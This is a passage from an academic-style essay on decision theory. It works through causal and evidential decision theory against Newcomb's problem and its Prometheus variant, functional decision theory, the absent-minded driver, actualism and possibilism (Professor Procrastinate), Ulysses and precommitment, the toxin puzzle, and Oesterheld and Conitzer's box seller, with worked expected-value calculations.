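The agent's own existence raises a different problem, which a simpler case helps explain. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the agent sees $1,000,000 in one and $1,000 in the other. The predictor put the million there because it expected her to take only that box even after seeing the money.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, as before. Schwarz points out in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that EDT now does too. The agent can see the million, so her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. On either theory, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000.

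After some discussion, many of the one-boxers among Schwarz's students agreed that their reasoning supports taking one box here too. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make the predictor likely to put the million in the box. This is a good reason to commit before the prediction, but it doesn't explain what an uncommitted agent gains by leaving $1,000 behind once she can see the million.

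### Created by a predictor

*You're in Newcomb's Box* replaces the million dollars in Newcomb's problem with the agent's existence. Two boxes each contain $100, and she may take both or only Box B. Before she chooses, she learns that a god called Prometheus created her. He had blueprints for many possible people and created only those he expected to take just Box B. His predictions were very good but not perfect.

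A causal decision theorist reasons from the fact that she exists. Her choice can't change what Prometheus did, so she takes both boxes and gets $200 instead of $100. EDT recommends the same, because she is certain that she exists whichever boxes she takes.

But few people who reason this way exist. Suppose Prometheus had blueprints for 500 people who would take one box and 500 who would take both, and correctly predicted the choices of 99 per cent of each group.

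| | Would take only Box B | Would take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprints | 500 | 500 |
| People Prometheus creates | 495 | 5 |
| Money each of them gets | $100 | $200 |

If existing is better than not existing, a blueprint for a one-boxer has much better prospects than one for a two-boxer. But the two-boxers who exist get twice as much as the one-boxers, so this argument for one-boxing differs from the usual one, that two-boxers end up poor. Two-boxing looks bad here only if we count the 495 two-boxers whom Prometheus never created, and it isn't clear that they have lost anything. As the essay notes, some people would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed.

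An agent who already exists has nothing to gain by taking only one box. She also could not have developed a disposition to one-box before Prometheus made his prediction, because he made it before she existed.

Aris Katsaris, one of the essay's readers, proposed a harsher version in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. Katsaris reckons that if Prometheus is right 99.99 per cent of the time, 10,000 people will choose mutilation for every one who takes the money. Katsaris would take the money, because he already knows who he is. This seems right, since mutilating himself would help neither him nor anyone else.

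### The decision procedure and its copies

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that an agent should treat her choice as the output of a decision procedure that others may also carry out or model. An accurate predictor has in effect worked out that output before acting on it. If the agent values existing enough, this reasoning favours taking only Box B, because Prometheus would probably not have created someone whose procedure led her to take both.

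*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that the theory sometimes recommends an option certain to be worse than another. Taking $100 when $200 is available looks like an example. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* answers a similar objection by considering how often each result occurs. In its example, agents who follow the theory die horribly once in a trillion trillion times and save $100 in almost all other cases. That is a good argument for being disposed to follow the theory, but a causal decision theorist will ask why an agent should follow it when she knows she is in the rare case.

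Schwarz develops this point with a case he calls *Procreation*. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children 60, and never existing 0. He thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he would never have existed if the theory recommended staying childless.

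- On functional decision theory, having children is worth 60 and staying childless is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10.
- On CDT, having children is worth 60 and staying childless is worth 100.

Functional decision theory therefore recommends having children, although the man already exists and staying childless would make him happier.

The case may seem unfair, because the father follows functional decision theory whichever theory the son follows. If father and son instead followed the same theory, a CDT father would have stayed childless, so sons who follow CDT would rarely exist. Any who did exist would still be better off childless. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* accepts that being rational sometimes leaves people worse off in a world rigged against rational people. Schwarz calls this the standard view in decision theory.

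### Natural selection and simulations

*You're in Newcomb's Box* then compares Prometheus to natural selection. We exist because our ancestors reproduced, so the essay suggests that anyone who takes one box should also try to have as many descendants as possible, even by immoral means. Its author hopes someone will refute this argument.

Several readers replied that natural selection doesn't predict anyone's choices. One supposed that a person has a 95 per cent chance of making the same choice as her parents about whether to have a child. Her choice would normally be evidence about theirs, but she already knows that they had a child, so it gives her no further evidence. The essay's defenders can accept this and still say that Prometheus is different, because he responded to a forecast of her own choice. But that reader's argument relies only on her knowing that she exists, and she knows that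 in the Prometheus case too.

If Prometheus predicted by simulation, a causal decision theorist could have the same kind of reason to take only Box B as in Newcomb's problem, since her choice might cause him to create the real person. Suppose that existing is worth $10,000 to the real person, and that she would take one box. If the agent cares about this person as much as about herself, and s is her credence that she is the simulation, taking one box is better when

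s × 10,100 > (1 − s) × 100,

which means that s must be more than about 1 per cent. If Prometheus only read the blueprints, s is zero and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

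## Why does the absent-minded driver change his plan on the road?

The absent-minded driver's actions affect how many choices he faces, whereas Sleeping Beauty can't affect how many times she wakes. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. He needs to leave the motorway at the second of two junctions, but they look alike, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

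| Where he leaves | Where he ends up | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First junction | a disastrous area | 0 |
| Second junction | home | 4 |
| Neither | a motel at the end of the road | 1 |

The driver reasons the same way at both junctions, so his choice at one is strong evidence of his choice at the other. *Absent-Minded Driver* points out that this resembles Newcomb's problem, though the correlation comes from the driver's poor memory rather than an outside predictor.

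### The plan made in the bar

Suppose first that the driver can't randomise. He can't plan to drive past one junction and leave at the next, because he can't tell them apart. Always leaving is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1, so he plans to drive on.

He then reaches a junction. Under his plan he passes both junctions, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while driving on is worth 1, so he wants to leave. But if he leaves whenever he reaches a junction, he would have left at the first, so he must be there now and should drive on. Like the man in Damascus, he finds each act worse than the other once he is sure he will do it.

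People often abandon a plan because they have learned something or want something different. Piccione and Rubinstein found the driver's change of plan paradoxical because neither has happened. He knew in the bar that he would reach a junction, and he still wants to get home.

He can do better by tossing a biased coin at each junction. If he drives on with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

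4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best value of p is 2/3, which makes the plan worth 4/3. But the driver's problem comes back when he reaches a junction. If he made this drive many times, he would reach the second junction two-thirds as often as the first. Reasoning as a thirder, he has a credence of 0.6 that he is at the first junction and 0.4 that he is at the second. If he now chooses a new p for the rest of the drive, its value seems to be

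0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

Calculated on the road, the driver's expected payoff is highest if he drives on with probability 1/3, which gives 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to his planned probability of 2/3. Calculated at the bar, however, driving on with probability 1/3 has an expected payoff of only 1.

He would want to change 1/3 too. If he had been using 1/3 all along, his credence that he was at the first junction would be 0.75, and the same calculation would give 1/2. Starting from 1/2, it would give 5/12. These values approach 4/9, the only probability he would not want to change. Judged from the bar, a plan to drive on with probability 4/9 is worth about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 his original plan was worth.

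### Where he is depends on what he does

Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the problem may come from treating "I am at the second junction" as a state. Savage's states have to be independent of the agent's acts, but whether the driver reaches the second junction depends on what he does at the first. They mention giving up maximising expected utility in such cases as one possible response.

The calculation that recommends 1/3 does seem to misuse this state. The driver's credence of 0.6 assumes that he drives on with probability 2/3, yet he keeps it at 0.6 while considering other values of p for both junctions. He could correct this by letting the credence vary with p. His credence that he is at the first junction is then 1/(1 + p), and the value of p becomes

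(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

Schwarz credits this formula to the appendix of Rabinowicz (2003), *Remarks on the absentminded driver*. The formula has a maximum of about 1.67 at about p = 0.53, so the driver still wants to change his plan. It gives too little weight to the disastrous area because a drive that ends there passes one junction, while a drive that ends at home or at the motel passes two and so counts twice.

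### Changing one act at a time

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. In their view, a driver at one junction knows that the same reasoning applies at the other, but he can determine only what he does at the junction where he is.

If the driver takes as given that he drives on with probability q at the other junction, his credence that he is at the first junction is 1/(1 + q).

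| | At the first junction | At the second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on now | 4 − 3q | 1 |
| Leave now | 0 | 4 |

Driving on is better by 4 − 3q at the first junction and worse by 3 at the second. Weighting these by his credences, he finds that driving on is better overall by

(4 − 3q − 3q)/(1 + q) = (4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

When q = 2/3, both acts have an expected value of 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar. He would prefer to drive on if q were lower and to leave if it were higher.

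The plan's value is 4p − 3p², so its slope is 4 − 6p. This slope is the sum of two effects. Driving on slightly more often at the first junction contributes 4 − 3p, and doing so at the second contributes −3p. A driver who follows CDT and has thirder credences counts the first effect under the possibility that he is at the first junction, and the second under the possibility that he is at the second. His reasoning agrees with the plan because these two possibilities together cover each effect once.

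Now suppose he thinks he is choosing for both junctions. He includes the effect at the second junction, −3p, when he imagines being at the first junction and again when he imagines being at the second. The total is 4 − 9p instead of 4 − 6p, and it is zero at p = 4/9, the value that Piccione and Rubinstein's driver eventually reached. He wants to leave too often because he has twice counted the loss from driving past the second junction.

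The EDT thirder in Sleeping Beauty made a similar mistake by counting her extra bet twice, in her credence and in her payoff. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, says that Piccione and Rubinstein implicitly assumed EDT by letting the driver's choice at the other junction vary with his present one. Neither they nor Aumann and colleagues mentioned the connection to EDT and CDT.

### Does he control the other junction?

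Piccione and Rubinstein were not convinced by Aumann and colleagues' reply. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would make a driver think that changing his act now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. A causal decision theorist can accept that the change is evidence about his later act but deny that it influences that act, as she does in the prisoner's dilemma with her twin. So the reply removes the inconsistency for her, but an evidential decision theorist with thirder credences still has to explain why she would abandon the plan.

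Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a case in which the driver, when he is at the first junction, does have some control over what happens at the second. A computer program makes his choices, driving on with probability 2/3. At each junction, he may let it run or replace it for the rest of the drive with a program that uses another probability, such as 1/3. If he is sure that he always lets it run, his credence that he is at the first junction is 0.6, so his expected payoff is 1.8 if he switches to 1/3 and 1.6 if he lets the program run.

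But this gives the driver an option he didn't have before, and he can take it into account in the bar. Suppose that whenever he has the chance, he replaces the program with probability n. His plan is worth

4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3,

which is highest at n = 1/4, where it is 1.375. This is more than the 4/3 he could get without the option. He is therefore right to want to replace the program sometimes, but this doesn't show that 2/3 was a bad plan for a driver who can't replace it.

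Some other replies also led back to 2/3. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) argued that we should not describe a decision so that the same agent can face two indistinguishable choices in a single drive. He treated the driver as two agents, either of whom might reach a junction first. If both use the same probability, 2/3 is the only equilibrium. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. Half the time, the one who drives on reaches a junction first and they get home, so the arrangement is worth 2, more than a single driver can achieve.

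Spohn (2025) argues in *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness* that the puzzle is about alternatives that an agent can't tell apart and picks out only by words such as "here" or "now". Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give an example without a forgetful person. A company puts the same recommendation program on many people's phones, which can't communicate during the day. If the program shows everyone the same thing, the company learns little, so each copy should choose at random.

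### Halfers on the road

Schwarz (2008) argued in an early draft of *The Absentminded Driver* that only thirders face the paradox. If the driver uses a fair coin, a halfer has a credence of 1/2 that the first toss comes up "leave". He divides the other half equally between being at the first junction and being at the second, so his credence in being at the first is 3/4. In general, if he continues with probability p, it is 1 − p/2.

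With these credences, a driver who follows EDT values each p at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar, and so he keeps to 2/3. But he has to accept the strange consequence that if he were deciding by a fair coin and learned that he was at the first junction, his credence that it would land on the side for driving on would be only 1/3. Lewis's answer to Sleeping Beauty has the same kind of consequence when the coin is still to be tossed.

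A halfer who follows CDT doesn't keep to the plan. If he drives on with probability q at the other junction, driving on now is better by

(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − (q/2) × 3 = 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q².

This is zero at about q = 0.743, which is worth about 1.316 in the bar.

| | Probability of driving on | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan in advance | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT thirder | 0.667 | 1.333 |
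| EDT halfer | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT halfer | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT thirder | 0.528 | 1.275 |

The two combinations that matched Beauty's best plan also match the driver's. The CDT halfer's loss is small, but his position is worse than the table suggests. Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, found that such a driver may prefer not to toss any coin he has decided to toss. With the payoffs used here, under Schwarz's 2008 formula, driving on and leaving are each worth about 1.485 when q is 0.743, but tossing a coin with that bias is worth only 1.316. The halfer thinks that if he is at the first junction, the coin is less likely to come up for driving on than its bias suggests. So at 0.743 he is indifferent between driving on and leaving, but would rather do either than toss the coin.

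Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about which credences were right, but they noticed that halfers could lose money on repeated bets. Hitchcock later showed this with his Dutch book.

### When the best plan is not the only stable one

Aumann and colleagues' approach allows the driver to follow the best plan but gives him no reason to choose it. Schwarz objected in his draft that when q is 2/3, leaving, driving on and tossing any coin are all worth 1.6 to the driver. If he has no reason to prefer the 2/3 coin, it is hard to see why he should be sure that he will use it. The man in Damascus had the same difficulty when his deliberation ended with both cities equally attractive.

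The driver also needs a way to randomise. Without one, neither leaving nor driving on is ratifiable, although always driving on is the best plan available. Aumann and colleagues considered this version uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagreed, arguing that rationality concerns how to choose among the options one has, which may not include randomising.

The original problem also assumes that if the driver can't distinguish the second junction from the first, he can't distinguish the first from the second either. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops assumptions of this kind and constructs a case in which the best plan is no longer stable in Aumann and colleagues' sense.

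Even when the best plan is ratifiable, worse plans may be too, as always defecting was for Dorothea. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which someone forgets his first choice before making a second. Suppose a man puts a parcel in one of two lockers in the morning and has to open one of them in the evening, when he no longer remembers which he used. The right-hand locker is more convenient.

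| | Opens the left locker | Opens the right locker |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the parcel in the left locker | 1 | 0 |
| Puts the parcel in the right locker | 0 | 2 |

The best plan is to use the right locker both times. But suppose he is sure he uses the left one. In the morning he expects to open the left locker later, so he puts the parcel in it. In the evening he expects the parcel to be there, so he opens it. He would gain only by changing both choices, but each time he decides, CDT tells him to treat the other choice as fixed.

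This example involves no double counting and no dispute between halfers and thirders, because the man always knows whether it is morning or evening. EDT doesn't necessarily help him either. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues study, an agent expects to make the same choice at moments she can't distinguish from the present one, but takes her choices at all other moments as given. If the man couldn't tell the two occasions apart, this version of EDT would lead him to the right locker.

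The driver can also get stuck with an inferior plan. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed in 1997 that a thirder values the drive at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 when he reaches a junction. His estimate rises because he might be at the second junction, where he has already escaped the disastrous area. Suppose someone at each junction offers him a payoff of 1.5 to abandon the drive. Always accepting is worth 1.5 in advance, more than any plan that involves refusing. But if he is sure that he will refuse the offer and then drive on with probability 2/3 at each junction, he values refusing at 1.6, so he refuses.

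Always accepting is also ratifiable. If the driver is sure that he always accepts, he must be at the first junction, where leaving would get him 0 and driving on would only bring him to another offer of 1.5. CDT therefore permits him to accept every offer or refuse every offer, and his choice depends on what he already expects himself to do.

He could avoid these inferior plans by working out the best plan again at each junction and carrying it out. In a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why Aumann and colleagues didn't recommend this. Piccione and Rubinstein considered it obvious that the driver should follow the best plan, but were puzzled that maximising expected utility at the junction didn't lead him to do so. Dai notes in the discussion that the replanning rule makes no use of the driver's credence about where he is, which leaves the puzzle about his beliefs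 unsolved.

Finding the best plan can also be difficult. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether any plan reaches a given value is *NP-hard*, even when the agent can't tell any of her choices apart. This means that no known method solves every large instance of the problem quickly. They point out that a CDT thirder can instead search for a ratifiable plan by starting with any plan and repeatedly making small improvements. But if she starts close to the plan of using the left locker both times, she will end up with that plan.

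## How should an agent treat choices it will make later?

The man with the two lockers got stuck with a bad plan because each time he chose, he took his other choice as given. Causal decision theorists usually give similar advice to agents who forget nothing. An agent directly controls only what she can do now, so she has to forecast what she will do next week, as Ramsey allowed in his footnote. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes CDT as treating a later decision like "any other random variable in the environment".

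But a later choice, unlike tomorrow's weather, may depend on what the agent does now. Lewis's dependency hypotheses allow for this, as they did for the effect of studying on an exam. The agent's credence in the later choice can therefore differ between present acts, but only because of the influence she thinks each act would have on it.

### Professor Procrastinate

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith devised the standard case in 1978. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) discusses a version in which an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Procrastinate is the best person to write the review and nothing would stop him from writing it, but he tends to put things off. Suppose the outcomes have these values.

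| What he does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write it | 0 |

If w is his credence that he would write the review after accepting, accepting is worth 10w, so he should accept only if w is above 0.5. At w = 0.1, accepting is worth 1, so CDT recommends declining.

Moral philosophers disagree about what he ought to do. *Actualists* think he ought to decline if he would not write the review after accepting, because declining would then be better than accepting. *Possibilists* think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he could perform over his life.

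An advantage of possibilism is that the professor can't use his own laziness to escape an obligation. But if he accepts, he brings about the worst outcome, and possibilists would say he should accept however bad that outcome was. If accepting and not writing were worth −1,000 instead of 0, accepting would have an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −899.

A friend who knew the professor well would also advise him to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman replied that the best advice is sometimes false. Suppose a child always does the opposite of what we tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. We should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. This reply is less convincing when the professor is deciding for himself, because he isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

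Christopher Woodard argued from a case that involves no moral obligations. A nervous flyer would benefit from a trip, but if she bought a ticket, she wouldn't board the plane. It is hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a possibilist could distinguish two obligations. The flyer ought to buy the ticket and board, but given that she wouldn't board, she ought not to buy it. The conditional obligation matters more when she is deciding whether to buy, because she needs advice that takes her likely behaviour into account.

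Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they accepted that the professor ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they reply that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to say no only because he wouldn't write after saying yes, so if he did say yes and write, he would not have had that obligation.

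Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that this reply doesn't work when what the professor ought to do depends on his beliefs. He believes today that he wouldn't write the review. He can make that belief false by writing the review next month, but he can't change the fact that he holds it today.

### What the professor can decide today

Hedden thinks the conflicting advice comes from a mistake about the professor's options. He argues that an agent's options are only the decisions she can make now. She must be able to carry out each option and believe that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Bodily acts often fail these tests. In one of his examples, a hiker named Jane could wade across a fast-flowing creek but seriously doubts that she can. She should instead evaluate *deciding* to wade across, which might end with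 her in the water.

The distinction can change what an agent should do. Hedden imagines someone who wants to skip church and believes that God punishes people who decide to stay away but not people who oversleep. Suppose staying at home is worth 5 more to her than going, and the punishment would subtract 100. If she thinks only 2 per cent of her absences would be deliberate, staying at home seems to be worth 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 3 more than going. But deciding to stay at home is worth 95 less than going, and this is the relevant figure because she has to make a decision.

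Hedden uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that someone can decide to do something only if she doesn't believe that the decision would be ineffective. If the professor is sure that he would never write the review, he can't decide to accept and write. He can decide to accept, leaving open whether he will write the review, or decide to decline, which is better. Even if he could decide to accept and write, the decision would have low expected utility because he probably wouldn't carry it out.

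*Options must be external* (2020) objects that Hedden's requirements leave no one with any options. Suppose a demon is ready to strike an agent down just before she makes a certain decision. She can't make it, so it isn't an option for her. Hedden requires that people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options, so it isn't an option for someone who shares hers but faces no demon. The same argument applies to every decision. Hedden answers in his thesis that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone whom a demon is about to disrupt. The objection is a reason to doubt that options depend only on what is in the agent's mind, but it doesn't make "accept and write" an option for the professor.

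Another approach counts a series of acts as an option if the agent can ensure it by what she intends now. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, call such a series *securable*. In one sense the professor can do both acts, since he can accept and, having accepted, he can write. But if he would put off the writing whatever he intended today, the series is not securable. He has no excuse for declining if a firm intention today would get the review written, because the series is then securable.

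### Partial control

Most people fall between these two cases. Their present intentions make a later act more likely but don't guarantee it. If the professor considers only "accept" and "decline", he may overlook ways of accepting that would change what he later does.

| Present act | Chance that he writes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | none | 5 |
| Accept | 0.1 | 1 |
| Accept and make a firm resolution | 0.4 | 4 |
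| Accept and promise a colleague a draft by Friday, at a cost of 1 | 0.7 | 6 |

In this example, he should accept and make the promise. CDT can recommend this because the promise influences his later choice. But his record may be a poor forecast of that choice. If he has written only one in ten of the reviews he agreed to write, that is good evidence of what happens when he accepts in his usual way, but it tells him little about what would happen if he accepted differently.

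His confidence may also affect his chances. Suppose the probability that he writes is 0.8 if he expects to write and 0.1 if he expects to fail. If he expects to write, accepting is worth 8 and he should accept. If he expects to fail, accepting is worth 1 and he should decline. Either expectation would be roughly right if he held it, so his evidence about himself doesn't settle which he should have.

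Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes between being certain of an outcome and thinking that one's decisions cannot affect it. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a terminal illness, whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but all she can do is plan around it. By contrast, a person may feel certain that she will adopt a child because a close friend she trusts says so, even though she has not yet made up her mind. The adoption still depends on her decision, so it would be unreasonable for her to wait for it as she would for the weather.

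Hieronymi uses such cases to argue against the view that people can't predict a decision and make it from the same point of view. She also mentions people who take on a commitment, such as becoming a whistleblower, partly because they are confident their resolve will hold. They use a forecast of their later choices the way CDT recommends, but the forecast gives them a reason to start rather than to decline.

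The professor's low credence that he will write the review is also compatible with the review being up to him. He should use that credence when he answers the invitation. But if he has already accepted and is sitting at his desk, it gives him no reason not to write the review. Writing is then worth 10 and not writing is worth 0, however unlikely he thought it was that he would get this far.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

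Economists have studied agents who know that their preferences will change. According to an article on doc.surf, Robert Strotz saw precommitment as a way to impose one's present intentions on a short-sighted future self, and he linked it to the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. We can treat the story as a two-stage decision. Ulysses first chooses whether to avoid the Sirens' island or sail past it. If he sails past, he hears their song and chooses whether to keep his course or turn towards the rocks. Before he sets out, he values the results as follows.

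- Sailing around the island is worth 5.
- Sailing past and keeping his course is worth 10.
- Sailing past and turning towards the rocks is worth 0.

Once Ulysses hears the Sirens' song, he will prefer to turn toward them. Peter Hammond contrasted naive with sophisticated choice in such cases, and Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

| Way of choosing | How it works | Result |
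|---|---|---|
| Naive | He adopts the plan that looks best now, without asking whether he will keep to it | He sails past, turns and gets 0 |
| Sophisticated | He predicts his later choice and picks the best first step given that prediction | He sails around and gets 5 |
| Resolute | He adopts the best plan and keeps to it because it was his plan | He sails past, keeps his course and gets 10 |

A causal decision theorist who predicts himself accurately is sophisticated. If he wrongly expects to keep his course, he will follow CDT, choose the route past the island and end up where the naive chooser does. If his crew can tie him to the mast, a sophisticated Ulysses will ask them to, even though being tied lowers the value of the voyage by 2, to 8. A resolute Ulysses will keep his course without being tied.

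Resolute choice conflicts with a principle McClennen called *separability*, which says that what an agent should do at a later stage depends only on what she can still bring about, and not on what she planned earlier or could have done instead. CDT fits this principle because it evaluates each act when the agent can perform it. Under CDT, Ulysses can't stay on course merely because he planned to. But the song changes his preferences, so we could blame his trouble on the song rather than on CDT.

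### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in 1983 that doesn't depend on a change in preferences. In Hedden's version, someone will offer you a drink in an hour, and drinking it would make you temporarily ill. You will receive a large sum if you decide *now* to drink it, and you keep the money whether or not you drink.

Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and the illness is worth -1. Deciding to drink and then drinking would be worth 99, compared with 0 if you don't decide to drink. But an hour from now, you will already have the money or have missed it, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this in advance, so you expect to refuse. On Bratman's theory, you therefore can't decide to drink, so you can't get the money.

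A sophisticated chooser correctly forecasts that she will refuse to drink, and that forecast prevents her from getting the money. A resolute chooser who knows that she keeps to her plans can decide to drink and ends up with 99. A causal decision theorist will object that when she lifts the glass, she is making herself ill for nothing. A one-boxer who leaves $1,000 behind when she can see the million faces the same objection.

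Hedden mentions another view, which some philosophers attribute to Elizabeth Anscombe, that there is no restriction on what we can decide. A prisoner on her way to an interrogation might decide not to betray her comrades while knowing that she will betray them. If that is possible, you could decide to drink, take the money, and then not drink, for a total of 100. Hedden finds the view somewhat implausible, and it does seem doubtful that someone who fully expects to pour the drink away has decided to drink it.

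### Paying for a binding commitment

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist has a similar reason to want control over her later choice. Suppose the predictor will examine her tomorrow and is right 99 per cent of the time. She knows that she will later take both boxes, so she expects $11,000. If she could bind herself today to take one box, and the predictor were just as accurate about agents who do this, she would expect $990,000. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she should pay up to $979,000 to bind herself.

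Once the predictor has examined her, an agent who follows CDT should pay nothing to commit to one-boxing. Whatever is in the opaque box, the commitment would lose her $1,000, so she should pay up to that amount to avoid it. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't think this change of mind is a serious objection to CDT, since only a commitment made before the examination influences what is in the box.

An evidential decision theorist changes her mind in the same way when both boxes are transparent. She would pay to commit to one-boxing before she sees what is in the boxes, but not afterwards.

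Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argued that if a decision rule leads agents to disaster only when they can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. Meacham (2010) discusses this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*. It can be used to answer the objection that a theory must be wrong if its followers would pay to stop themselves from following it. In one of their cases, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, and God will expel her from Eden only if she takes infinitely many. No single slice makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she does better by taking each one. She therefore takes them all and is expelled. If she could have bound herself, she would have stopped at some large finite number.

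Meacham argues that their principle has surprising implications for other debates and that we should reject it. The principle would answer the complaint that two-boxers end up poor, since they would have bound themselves to one-box if they could. It would also excuse the evidential decision theorist's losses in Conitzer's white and black rooms, since on Sunday she would have bound herself to refuse the later bets. So anyone who uses those losses against EDT can't also use the principle to defend CDT.

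Other philosophers have built the commitment into the theory. Schwarz groups together several theories on which an agent should choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. These include functional decision theory and a "cohesive" theory that Meacham considers. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* suggests instead treating the reason for keeping a commitment as something outside decision theory, like cooperating with one's past self. A causal decision theorist could then keep her account of which act has the best effects, but add a reason to do something else.

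### The seller of boxes

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem gains $1,000 even if the opaque box is empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a causal decision theorist voluntarily loses money. In their case, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

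Whichever box he buys, it has a 25 per cent chance of containing $3. His expected gain is therefore 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

A causal decision theorist uses his present credences about what the seller did. Let p₁ be his credence that she expected him to buy the first box, p₂ that she expected him to buy the second, and p₀ that she expected him to buy neither. Then his credence that there is money in each box is

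- first box: p₀ + p₂
- second box: p₀ + p₁.

These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying the corresponding box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so according to CDT he should buy it. Suppose p₀ is 0.2, p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.3. He then has a credence of 0.7 that the second box is full, and values buying it at $1.10. Once he has bought it, his credence falls to 0.25 and he regrets the purchase.

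The buyer resembles the man in Damascus, except that he can avoid any loss by walking away. None of his three options is ratifiable. If he is sure he will buy one box, he would do better to buy the other. If he is sure he will buy neither, he thinks both are probably full, so he would expect to do better by buying one.

He might avoid the loss by tossing a fair coin to choose a box. If the seller couldn't foresee the result, he would gain $0.50 on average. But CDT gives him no reason to prefer the toss to buying whichever box looks better. The seller could also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she saw one, which would make tossing it worse than buying nothing.

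The seller doesn't need to be very accurate either. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents from buying at least one of the boxes, but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a computer program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

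They then add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

| What he does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Refuses on Monday and buys nothing on Tuesday | $0 |
| Pays on Monday | −$0.20 |
| Refuses on Monday and buys a box on Tuesday | −$0.25 |

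On Monday, the buyer forecasts that he would buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20 to prevent the purchase. He loses it for certain, although he could have kept it by refusing both offers. On Tuesday, he would have expected to profit from buying the box.

Like the professor, the buyer on Monday can't trust himself to make the best later choice, so he settles for second best. An evidential decision theorist who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the buyer's problem comes from Tuesday's purchase, not from his reasoning on Monday. But CDT recommends that purchase, so it isn't a weakness like the professor's later failure.

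The buyer also lacks the usual excuse for changing his mind. In Newcomb's problem, a commitment is useful before the prediction is made but not after. In the buyer's case, nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. He wants the same thing on both days and learns nothing new about the boxes. But on Monday he treats Tuesday's purchase as evidence about which box is empty, whereas on Tuesday he holds the contents fixed while he considers the same purchase.

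### Judging a sequence of choices

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on CDT, Paul Weirich replies that objections based on sequences of choices, such as Arif Ahmed's, rely on a controversial standard. He argues that an agent doesn't directly control a whole sequence, so we should compare each choice in it with the alternatives at the time. On his view, a sequence is rational if every choice in it is rational.

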